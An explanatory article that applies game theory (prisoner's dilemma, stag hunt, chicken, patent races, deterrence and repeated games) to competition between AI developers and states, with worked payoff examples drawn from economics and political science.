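# Game theory applied to the economics and politics of AI development

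## What is a game, and which few games does the debate about AI rest on?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, and economists, political scientists and biologists have since used it to explain price wars, arms races and fights between animals. Since about 2013, researchers have also applied it to the companies and states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as any situation in which someone can do well only by anticipating how others will respond. Two AI companies that each wonder how fast the other is moving are in a game.

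Frontier AI developers are the firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or state-run projects that train the most capable AI systems of the day. A developer trains a system by processing huge amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, then corrects the result with further training and testing. Chips, electricity and experienced researchers are scarce. A developer that releases a stronger system first can hope to attract customers and investors, and a state can hope for military advantage. Many game-theoretic models assume that the contest ends in a single prize, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people.

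Safety work draws on the same scarce resources. It includes testing whether a new system would help someone build a weapon, studying why it misbehaves, retraining it, and releasing it to a few users before the rest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats such work as reducing capability, because checks and staged releases slow progress while they lower risk. Safety work also uses computing power, since a chip that is running a safety experiment is not training the next model. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control much more capable systems. It disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a news report that the team never got its promised share.

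The size of the tax is still in dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present the other side's best reply, which is that safety researchers need capable systems to study and may soon need them as assistants, so a developer that slows down also slows its safety research. The simplest models leave out this complication. In them, a developer either races (develops as fast as possible) or paces (develops only as fast as safety work can keep up).

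### Two developers and one table

Two equally strong developers, A and B, must each choose whether to race or to pace without knowing the other's choice. The developers are the players, and racing and pacing are their strategies. In longer games, a strategy is a full plan that covers everything the other side might do. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In each cell of this table, A's payoff comes first.

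| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both pace, they share the market with well-tested systems and get 3 each. If only one races, it takes most of the market and gets 5, and the other gets 1. If both race, neither pulls ahead and both skimp on testing, so each gets 2.

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. A gets more by racing whatever B does, so game theorists call racing a strictly dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paced.

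Better guesses about the rival would not change A's choice. Suppose A thinks B will pace with probability q. Racing is then worth 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q on average, and pacing is worth 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Racing is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every possible q. Each player therefore needs to know only its own payoffs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997).

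The outcome in which both developers race is also the table's only Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A developer that switches to pacing while the other races lowers its payoff from 2 to 1. Mutual pacing is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to racing.

A game with this order of payoffs is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two arrested robbers freedom for a confession that convicts the other. Both confess, and both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. The order is usually written T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (here 5), R the reward when both cooperate (3), P the punishment when both defect (2), and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone (1). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum print a table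 for AI with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. It describes the same game, because dominance depends only on the order, and they warn readers not to rely on anything else about the numbers. The sizes do matter, though, once players have to weigh probabilities.

Payoffs need not be selfish, either. A developer's leaders might care mostly about the fate of humanity and believe that humanity is safer with their company in front. If a rival's leaders believe the same about their own company, the order of the payoffs can be the same as before, and both sides can end up with less of what they value than if both had paced.

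The loss comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of a player's choice that falls on others and that the player ignores. The classic case is a pasture open to every herdsman in a village. The owner of an extra cow keeps all the income from it, while everyone bears the wear on the grass. In the table, if A switches from pacing to racing while B paces, A gains 2 and B loses 2. If A switches while B races, A gains 1 and B loses 3. In a zero-sum game, one player can gain only what the other loses. This game is not zero-sum, because the payoffs add up to 6 when both pace and to 4 when both race. The word "race" suggests one winner and one loser, but both players can end up worse off than if both had paced.

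### Promises, commitments and repetition

An agreement between the two developers to pace would not settle the matter if nobody could enforce it. If A expects B to keep the agreement, A gets 5 by breaking it, and if A expects B to break it, A still does better by breaking it. Game theorists call promises that nobody can enforce "cheap talk."

Letting B see A's choice before making its own does not help. Suppose A goes first and paces. B then gets 3 from pacing or 5 from racing, so it races. A can foresee this, so it is choosing between 1 from pacing and 2 from racing, and it races too. Game theory treats moves as simultaneous when neither player knows the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two firms that plan marketing campaigns months apart without knowing of each other's plans. The same applies to two developers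 that start secret training runs in March and June.

Unlike a promise, a commitment binds a player's later choices in a way others can see and believe. The stock example is the story that Cortez, on landing in Mexico, burned his ships in full view of the Aztecs, so that his soldiers had no way to retreat and everyone knew it. Committing alone to pace would be a poor move for A here, because B would race and leave A with 1. A contract that penalized each developer by more than 2 for racing would make pacing the dominant strategy for both, because racing alone would then bring less than 3 and racing against a racer would bring less than 1.

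All this assumes a one-shot game, in which the players meet once. In a repeated game they meet again and can respond to each other's earlier choices, so if one developer races now, the other may refuse to hold back later. John Nash saw early on that this can make cooperation stable when the players do not know which round will be the last. It is unclear whether AI development is a repeated game. Developers release new systems every few months, which suggests that it is. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finish line, and for advocates of racing that line is AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. If there is such a line, nobody will be able to punish the player who crosses it first.

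### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

The prisoner's dilemma is unusual in having a dominant strategy. In most games, the sensible choice depends on what the other player is likely to do. A small change to the prisoner's dilemma can remove the dominant strategy. Each of the other games below keeps the numbers 5, 3, 2 and 1 but swaps two that are adjacent in the ranking.

| Game | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Equilibria without chance |
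|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | both race |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | both pace, or both race |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | one races and the other paces |
| Deadlock | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | both race |

In the stag hunt, each developer prefers mutual pacing to racing alone. That could be the case if both believed that a lead won with an untested system was not worth having. The name comes from a fable that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can desert the other and catch a hare alone. A player who expects the other to cooperate has no reason to defect, so mutual pacing holds once reached. Mutual racing also holds, because a player who expects the other to defect does best to defect too, but both players prefer mutual pacing.

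Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on how much the players trust each other. If A thinks that B will pace with probability q, A's expected payoff is 1 + 4q from pacing and 2 + q from racing, so A should pace when q is above one third. If being left behind is much worse, so that the payoff for pacing alone is −1 instead of 1, the threshold rises to three fifths. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, would then race. This makes racing the risk-dominant equilibrium, which it is whenever T + P is greater than R + S. Two developers that both prefer mutual pacing can therefore end up racing out of caution alone.

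Chicken changes the bottom of the ranking by making mutual racing the worst outcome for both players. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. Biologists call this game hawk-dove. Each player wants to race if the other paces and to pace if the other races, so there are two equilibria, each with a different player racing. In both, the player that races gets 5 and the one that paces gets 2.

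The outcome of chicken depends on which player convinces the other that it will not give way. A driver who visibly disables the steering wheel leaves the other no sensible choice but to swerve. The value of a commitment depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a developer that can commit itself to pace leads its rival to pace too, and both get 5. In chicken, a commitment to race makes the rival yield, but if both developers commit at the same time, both get their worst payoff.

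When neither player can commit and nothing distinguishes them, chicken also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Let r be the probability that B races. Racing is then worth 5 − 4r to A, and pacing 3 − r. The two are equal when r is two thirds, and if both players race with that probability, neither can gain by changing. They crash four times in nine and average about 2.3 each, less than the 3 they would get by both pacing. A worse crash makes racing rarer but does not eliminate it. If the crash were worth −10 instead of 1, each would race one time in seven, and they would crash once in 49.

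Deadlock rarely comes up in arguments about AI, but knowing about it helps avoid the common mistake of calling a game a prisoner's dilemma just because racing is dominant. Racing is also dominant in deadlock, but both players would rather both race than both pace. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides an example, in which players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. In a single round, a player gets 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 when both are unsafe, 1 when both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. These payoffs make a single round a deadlock, and the game becomes a dilemma only when the total includes the risk of ruin that builds up over the rounds. Calling AI development a prisoner's dilemma therefore requires showing both that racing is dominant and that the developers would be better off if they all paced than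 if they all raced.

### What a model can show

A model shows what follows from stated assumptions. Anyone who accepts the payoffs 5, 3, 2 and 1, and that each player picks the option with the higher payoff, has to conclude that both developers race. The algebra can't show that these payoffs are right for OpenAI and Anthropic, or for the United States and China, because they combine guesses about what a lead is worth, what happens to the loser and how likely an accident is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their table as a fair summary of what advocates of racing believe, then spend most of their paper arguing that those beliefs are wrong. Roussel and colleagues instead vary some of the guesses, and find that the two states in their model race under some values and pause under others, while in between the result depends on trust. They fix the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at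 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers, which they concede are very uncertain.

Some of the table's assumptions are easy to miss because they are in its set-up rather than its numbers. The table treats each developer as a single decision-maker, although companies and governments have factions that often quarrel in public. It also gives each developer only two speeds to choose from.

An equilibrium shows which outcomes are stable, not what the other player will actually do, as Roussel and colleagues say of their own framework. Theorists also disagree about whether observation could ever count against game theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats as one of the two main philosophical questions about it. Some take the theory to be an account of how people reason, which experiments can count against, while others take it to be a branch of mathematics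 that no conduct could refute. If a developer paces when the payoff table implies it should race, the second group will conclude that the payoffs were wrong. That position is consistent, but it makes it easy to explain any conduct afterwards by choosing payoffs to fit. We can learn about AI developers from a payoff table only if its author sets the numbers beforehand, using evidence other than the choices the table is supposed to explain.

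## How did economists use game theory to explain competition and races to invent?

In 1838, more than a century before John Nash defined the Nash equilibrium, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out an example of one. He studied a duopoly, a market with two sellers, in which two owners of mineral springs sell identical water. Each owner decides how much to supply, and the price falls as the total supply rises.

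Suppose that the water costs nothing to produce and that the price is 12 minus the total supply. A single owner would do best to supply 6 units at a price of 6, for a profit of 36. With two owners, if B supplies q, A earns the most by supplying (12 − q)/2. Both supplying 4 is the only outcome in which neither can earn more by changing its own supply. The price is then 4 and each earns 16. If they split the single owner's 6 units equally, each would earn 18, but A could then earn 20.25 by raising its supply from 3 to 4.5. The owners lose part of their profit to competition for the same reason that both developers race in the prisoner's dilemma, although here the people who buy water gain from it.

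With n owners the price is 12/(n + 1), so it approaches zero, the cost of production, as n grows. This let Cournot treat monopoly and perfect competition as the two ends of one scale. Critics such as the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, writing in 1883, thought his method was mistaken because A has no reason to assume that B will keep its supply fixed when A changes its own, if B's best supply depends on A's.

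### From Cournot to Nash

According to *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (Myerson, 1999), John von Neumann built on a remark by Émile Borel in 1928 to account for players' reactions to each other. He had each player choose a strategy for the whole game. For example, supplier A might choose the plan "Supply 4 this year, and next year match whatever B did." Because the plan already contains every reaction, a player can choose it before the game starts, without seeing the other's plan. B may react to A's supply, but B's plan for reacting does not change when A changes its own plan.

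Von Neumann also analyzed games in which a predictable player loses. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads will soon lose every round, but one who shows heads at random half the time breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. Von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value that each side can guarantee itself on average, by randomizing if necessary. He and Oskar Morgenstern added a justification for weighting payoffs by their probabilities, as the calculations for the stag hunt and chicken do, in the 1947 second edition of their book.

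The theory still could not explain Cournot's duopoly, which is not zero-sum because the owners earn 32 together when they compete and 36 when they collude. For games with more than two players, von Neumann assumed that players would form coalitions and act as one. Myerson shows what that assumption leaves out with an example from a 1948 review of the book. A seller has one object and two possible buyers, one who would pay more for it and another who knows more about what similar objects sell for. The reviewer worked out which coalitions would form, but this left out the interesting question of what the better-informed buyer would reveal.

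Nash removed these restrictions in a two-page note that reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 1949. He defined equilibrium for any number of players, whether or not their payoffs sum to zero, and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize their choices. In 1951 he added that negotiation could be modeled as a series of moves within the game. Economists could then ask why a coalition would form and whether its members would lie to each other, instead of taking the coalition for granted.

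In 1965 Reinhard Selten ruled out equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out. In 1967 and 1968 John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players know different things. Both additions matter for races and auctions.

People regularly make inconsistent choices in experiments, which seems to be a problem for a theory of rational players. Myerson's best defence is that economists mostly want to judge institutions. If a market works badly in a model full of confused people, the remedy might be to educate them, but if it works badly even when everyone understands it and competently pursues their own interest, the rules need changing. This is a good reason to use the theory to find flaws in rules, but it is less of a reason to use it to forecast what a particular company will do next year.

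### A contest for one prize

Cournot's sellers share a market, but firms that compete to invent something often want a prize that only one can have. In the simplest model, called a contest, each of n firms spends money on effort and can't get it back, whether it wins or loses. Each firm's chance of winning a prize worth V equals its share of the total spending. If firm A spends $30 million and firm B spends $10 million, A has a 75% chance of winning.

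Let V be the value of the prize, x one firm's spending, and Y its rivals' combined spending. The firm's expected profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x. An extra dollar adds VY/(x + Y)² to its expected winnings, so it should keep spending until that amount falls to one dollar. If all n firms are alike, each spends the same, so Y equals (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives x = (n − 1)V/n² for each firm and (n − 1)V/n in total. For a prize of $100 million, the formula gives these amounts.

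| Firms | Each spends | All spend | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25m | $50m | $25m |
| 3 | $22.2m | $66.7m | $11.1m |
| 5 | $16m | $80m | $4m |
| 10 | $9m | $90m | $1m |

As more firms join the race, each spends less but total spending rises. Two firms that spend $25 million apiece each have an even chance of winning, and they would have the same chance if they spent only $5 million apiece. The lower spending would not last, because a firm whose rival spends $5 million can raise its expected profit from $45 million to about $60 million by spending about $17 million.

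The figures depend on how strongly effort affects the odds. If each firm's chance depended on the square root of its spending, two firms would together spend a quarter of the prize instead of half. Some models of AI competition also use contests, so their figures depend on a similar assumption.

### Why firms may spend too much on a discovery

In a simple contest, all the spending is waste because the prize exists whether or not anyone spends anything. Research spending can be useful because an invention does not exist until somebody finds it, and more research leads to it sooner. Around 1980, economists built this difference into models of patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent and the others get nothing.

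In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm pays a sum x at the start, which gives it an arrival rate h(x). This is the chance per unit of time that the firm makes the discovery, given that it has not yet done so. A rate of 0.1 a year means an average wait of ten years. The rates of independent firms add up, so with two such firms the first discovery takes five years on average. Each firm's chance of being first is its own rate divided by the total, so random discovery times lead to the contest formula, with arrival rates in place of dollars.

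Suppose one of the two firms doubles its rate to 0.2. The average wait for the invention falls from five years to three years and four months. The firm's chance of winning rises from a half to two thirds, and its rival's falls to one third. Together, the firms gain only the 20 months, but the faster firm also increases its chance of winning by one sixth at its rival's expense. Firms may invest too much because they don't take into account this loss to their rivals, which is an externality.

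Loury's analysis shows that, for any fixed number of firms, each spends more than would maximize their combined profit. Adding firms makes each spend less, but the first discovery still comes sooner on average. When research is more productive at a larger scale, at least up to a point, too many firms enter, and they keep entering until expected profits fall to zero.

"Too much" has a narrow meaning here, because Loury's comparison does not account for any difference between an invention's value to its owner and its value to everyone else. A drug may be worth far more to patients than its patent is to the manufacturer. If so, firms that race for the patent could still be spending too little on research.

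Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, showed that Loury's result about rivals reverses when firms pay for research over time: more rivals make each firm spend more, not less. Let a be the combined arrival rate of a firm's rivals and r the interest rate. In Loury's model, a firm pays x once at the start, so its expected profit is Vh/(a + h + r) − x. In Lee and Wilde's model, it pays a fixed cost F at the start and then x per unit of time until somebody wins, so its expected profit is (Vh − x)/(a + h + r) − F. The chance of winning later gives a firm a reason to spend less now, and more rivals reduce the value of that chance. Loury's conclusions that each firm overspends and that too many firms enter hold in both models.

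The version with running costs seems to fit AI developers better, because they pay for researchers and electricity as long as they stay in the race. But they also commit large sums to data centres before they know what their rivals will do, so neither version fits exactly.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, studied which research projects firms choose as well as how much they spend. They found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the socially best level, and that firms may work too fast while taking too few risks. Risk here means the chance that a research project fails, not danger to the public.

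### When a laggard gives up

In these early models, a firm that has searched for ten years is no closer to success than one that starts today. Since no firm can be ahead, none has a reason to give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) introduced a model in which experience improves a firm's chance of success and firms respond to each other's progress.

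One model of a patent race begins with two firms, one of which starts research slightly earlier than the other. Each firm's chance of making the discovery at any given moment rises with the time it has spent on research. A firm alone in the race expects a profit, but if both firms stay to the end, both expect losses. The later firm therefore drops out immediately, however small the other's head start.

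The reason becomes clear by working backwards from later in the race. The firm with the head start always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach a point where it can expect to cover its costs even if its rival never quits. From then on it will stay, and the laggard, which still expects a loss, will have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the laggard leaves at the start and saves its money. Economists call this preemption. The laggard might have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery first, but it still leaves because it can never become the favourite.

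The result also requires that neither firm can commit to staying in the race. If the laggard could bind itself to continue whatever happened, the leader would leave instead. The result therefore depends on Selten's refinement, because without it the laggard's empty threat to stay could support an equilibrium.

A firm that is behind has more reason to continue if it can leapfrog the leader, meaning overtake it in progress. Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, a preliminary discovery that everyone can observe and then a patentable design. A less experienced firm may get lucky and begin the second stage while its rival is still on the first. The former leader may then be the one to quit. For some costs and prizes, both firms therefore compete even though both would lose money if neither ever gave up.

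Firms can also leapfrog each other when they have poor information about their rivals. In another of their models, firms advance in steps and learn of each other's efforts only after each period. Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step in a period costs 1, and two steps cost 3. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

If the two firms are level and one step from the end, each gets 9 on average when both take one step and 7 when both sprint by taking two. A firm that sprints alone gets 17, and the other gets −1. If the firms can choose only between these two speeds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sprint.

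A firm one step behind can catch up only by sprinting while the leader takes a single step. If the leader never sprinted, the laggard would try this, but if the leader always sprinted, the laggard would drop out and the leader's sprinting would waste money. In equilibrium both firms therefore choose at random, with the leader sprinting 70 per cent of the time and the laggard dropping out 80 per cent of the time. A firm two steps behind always drops out, because even if it sprinted it would still be behind, with an expected payoff of zero.

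Raising the prize makes tied firms sprint over a longer stretch of the race. With these costs, doubling the prize from 20 to 40 extends the sprint from the last 6 steps to the last 12. A longer patent would have the same effect, and the extra effort would mostly be wasted on duplicate work unless the public gained enough from an earlier discovery. Shortening the delay before firms learn of each other's progress makes it harder for the one behind to catch up before the leader responds. As the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough to drive the rival out.

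Harris and Vickers, in papers published in 1985 and 1987, studied preemption, leapfrogging and why firms that fall behind give up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) group these papers with the 1983 work as models in which firms observe and respond to each other's progress. If these models apply to AI, developers that are nearly level should race hardest, and one that falls well behind may give up. But laggards quit in these models because only one firm wins the prize, which cannot cover the costs of two, so a developer that can be profitable in third place does not have this reason to quit.

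### Spectrum auctions and the evidence for the theory

Patent race models are difficult to check against real laboratories, partly because nobody can observe a firm's arrival rate. The predictions also depend on how firms pay for research. Loury's version predicts that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, while Lee and Wilde's, in which firms pay for research over time, predicts that each spends more. Evidence that firms with more rivals spend more on research would therefore favour Lee and Wilde's version. It would not show whether firms spend too much, because both versions imply that they do whichever way spending responds to rivals.

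Auctions gave game theorists a better chance to apply their work, because the seller sets the rules. From 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned licences to use radio frequencies. Game theorists played a critical part in designing the auctions, which raised billions of dollars for the government. Myerson calls them a practical demonstration of the power of auction analysis.

Game theory can be used to analyse an auction in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a licence is worth $10 million to one bidder, bidding less could lose her the licence at a price she would gladly have paid, and bidding more could make her pay more than it is worth to her. Bidding exactly $10 million is her best choice whatever the others do, so the seller can learn what the licence is worth to her without having to trust her.

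William Vickrey published his early analysis of auctions in 1961, in a specialised finance journal. According to Myerson, leading theorists were uncomfortable with the subject because auctions did not fit the standard theory of competitive markets. Once Harsanyi had shown how to model players with different information, auctions became a standard example. Myerson thinks their use as an example matters more than the revenue governments get from them, because economists could apply what they learned about auctions to bargaining and public projects.

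The revenue is also an imperfect measure of the theory's success, because the licences were valuable and a less careful design might have raised billions too. The seller in an auction decides who may bid, what a bid commits the bidder to and what the winner pays. No one has that much control over a research race, although patent law sets the size of the prize. The auctions are therefore better evidence that game theory can help people design rules than that it can predict how firms will race when nobody has designed the rules.

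### A disaster that strikes every firm

The loser of a patent race loses the money it spent on research, but it can limit that loss by quitting. The discovery poses no danger to the winner. Fudenberg and Koh say their model of AI development differs from this earlier work on patent races because research creates a risk of disaster that all the firms share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also builds on patent races, and adds a catastrophe that can begin at any laboratory and would destroy what every laboratory stands to gain.

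The mathematics of arrival rates also applies to AI development, with one rate for discovery and a second for disaster. A developer that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the prize but may also raise the rate of disaster for everyone. In Gan's model, each of three equal laboratories considers only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. This externality adds to the one in Loury's model, in which a firm ignores how much it reduces its rivals' chances of winning.

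Winning is worth nothing if a shared disaster comes first, so the risk of one also gives the leader a reason to slow down that it never has in an ordinary patent race. For a laggard, quitting no longer limits its losses. A firm that leaves a patent race stops paying for research and loses nothing more, but a developer that leaves an AI race is still exposed to a disaster caused by those who stay in.

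## How did political scientists use it to explain arms races, deterrence and cooperation?

Nuclear weapons forced governments to confront the risk of a shared disaster long before anyone modelled one for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals almost everywhere, but neither could gain from a war that destroyed both. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that most conflicts mix opposed and common interests in this way. A union on strike, for example, does not win by bankrupting the employer. Only a war of extermination is zero-sum. Everything short of that, from a strike to a limited war, is a form of bargaining, because what each side gets depends on what the other decides.

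### Threats and tied hands

A government's threat to start a nuclear war over a border post is hard to believe, because the war would harm it far more than losing the post would. Selten's 1965 refinement excludes such threats from equilibrium. Schelling had already argued that someone could make such a threat believable by visibly and irreversibly changing their own incentives beforehand.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so won't prove it, but he could make a binding bet with a third person and forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the contract, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by giving up some of his freedom. This can fail if the seller pays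 the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, or if she has already committed herself to a price of $19,000, in which case there is no sale.

A government can make it much harder for itself to stay out of a war by stationing a small garrison that cannot retreat, even if the garrison is too weak to stop an invasion. A government can also make a threat that leaves something to chance. Nobody would believe a threat to start a war that ruins both sides, but a government can take a step that makes such a war somewhat more likely and leave it to the rival to back down before the risk grows.

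A threat of destruction works only if the enemy expects to survive by complying. If one side could destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack, the vulnerable side may strike first for fear of losing them. A country can therefore make itself less safe by making its rival more vulnerable, so each side has an interest in the other remaining able to retaliate.

### How people agree without talking

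Rivals who want to avoid a collision must often coordinate without negotiating. Schelling gave small groups of people puzzles in which they won a prize only if their answer matched that of a partner they could not communicate with. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, which each person picks because they expect the other to expect them to pick it.

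Focal points also worked when the partners' interests differed. In one version, matching on heads paid A $3 and B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Still, 15 of the 22 Bs chose heads, because they expected the As to choose it. In another game, two people each claimed a share of $100, and both got nothing if their claims totaled more than $100. Of the 40 people asked, 36 claimed $50.

Schelling described his sample as unscientific, and many of the respondents lived in New Haven, which may explain the choice of a railway station. He still drew a lesson for limited war. Two armies can both recognise a river as a stopping line without communicating. Two governments can likewise both recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit, whereas "only a few small nuclear weapons" has no obvious stopping point.

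### Why peaceful states arm against each other

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that all want to keep what they have still end up in arms races. He treated disarmament as a stag hunt, in which a state will arm if it doubts that the others will disarm. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so even a trustworthy neighbour may become a threat later.

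Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem Jervis called the security dilemma. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade.

Two conditions ease the security dilemma. The first is that defending is cheaper than attacking. If each state can offset a dollar of its rival's arms with 50 cents of its own, and state A adds $100 million, then state B restores its safety with $50 million, A answers with $25 million, and total spending never exceeds $200 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50, the same first step leads to $150 million, then $225 million, and so on without limit. The second condition is that weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack, so that a state can protect itself without alarming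 others. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Same weapons for both** | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states must prepare to attack | Arming still alarms rivals, but all can be fairly safe |
| **Different weapons** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression can pay | Safest, because states can protect themselves without threatening others |

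Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and those beliefs can be wrong. Most European governments concluded from Prussia's quick victories under Bismarck that the next war would also reward the attacker. Before 1914 they recruited allies, matched each other's armies and felt strong pressure to strike first once war seemed likely. In the war itself, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

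Jervis thought that nuclear weapons had much the same effect as a strong defence. No country could protect its cities, but each could destroy an attacker in return, and the missiles needed to do so cost the United States less than one per cent of its national product. Missiles on submarines came close to the safest case because they were hard to find and probably too inaccurate to destroy the other side's missiles, so one side could add more of them without forcing the other to respond.

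*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) disputes the assumption that states always do worse as attack gets easier. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are likely, but they are short and do relatively little damage. States do worst when the advantage is moderate, because they must pay for large forces to deter attack, and the wars that still happen are longer and more destructive.

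### Why states fight when they could settle

An arms race need not end in war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most existing theories, including the security dilemma, did not explain why states fail to reach such a settlement.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a model that makes the puzzle exact. Two states dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. Fighting is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, A expects 0.48 and B expects 0.32. Any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is at least as good as war for both. The width of that range is always d, the amount that war would destroy.

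Fearon found three ways in which rational leaders could fail to reach a deal within the range. In the first, one side knows something that the other does not and has a reason to lie about it. Suppose B does not know whether A's chance of winning is 0.5 or 0.8. A weak A would accept 0.4, but a strong A would fight if offered less than 0.64. B can guarantee peace by offering 0.64, which leaves it with 0.36. Or it can offer 0.4, which leaves it with 0.6 if A is weak and an expected 0.16 from war if A is strong. The low offer is better on average as long as B thinks the chance that A is strong is below about 55 per cent, so B can calculate correctly and still end up at war. B cannot find out A's strength by asking, because a weak A would also claim to be strong.

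The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but one of them would later break it. Say the territory yields 1 a year for ten years, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield. A's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and 0.8 from next year on. If B fights now, it expects 0.56 a year, or 5.6 in total. If it waits, it gets at most 1 this year, but from next year A can demand at least the 0.64 a year it would expect from a war, which leaves B with at most 4.24 in total. B therefore attacks. Both would do better if A promised B 0.6 every year, but once A was stronger it would have no reason to keep that promise. Better information would not help, because both sides already know every number in this example.

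Fearon's third explanation is that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be split. He found this one weak, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell added that the two states could hold a lottery that gave A the throne with the same probability as a war would, and both would avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, so Powell concluded that indivisibility is another commitment problem.

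Powell also thought that scholars relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength. In the standard models without hidden information, a state always prefers to concede whatever will satisfy its rival. But in 1939, Britain became less willing to give Hitler what he wanted as it learned more about his aims.

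### Agreements that enforce themselves

No court enforces agreements between states, but parties that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes enforce their own agreements by withdrawing cooperation from whoever cheats. The simplest strategy for doing this is the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

Take the prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 1. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is lower if players are impatient or if the game may end before the next round. When both use the grim trigger and keep pacing, each gets

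3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player that races now gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sums by 1 − δ shows that pacing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 2/3. In standard notation, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If players discount later rounds only because the game might end, cooperation can survive when each round has at most a one-in-three chance of being the last.

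The threat is credible in Selten's sense, because once each player expects the other to race for ever, neither gains by pacing alone. But a single mistake or false alarm ends cooperation permanently, and both players would then be tempted to agree to start again, which weakens the threat. The strategy also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Neither player can be punished for racing in that round, so both race. Since they will race in the last round whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

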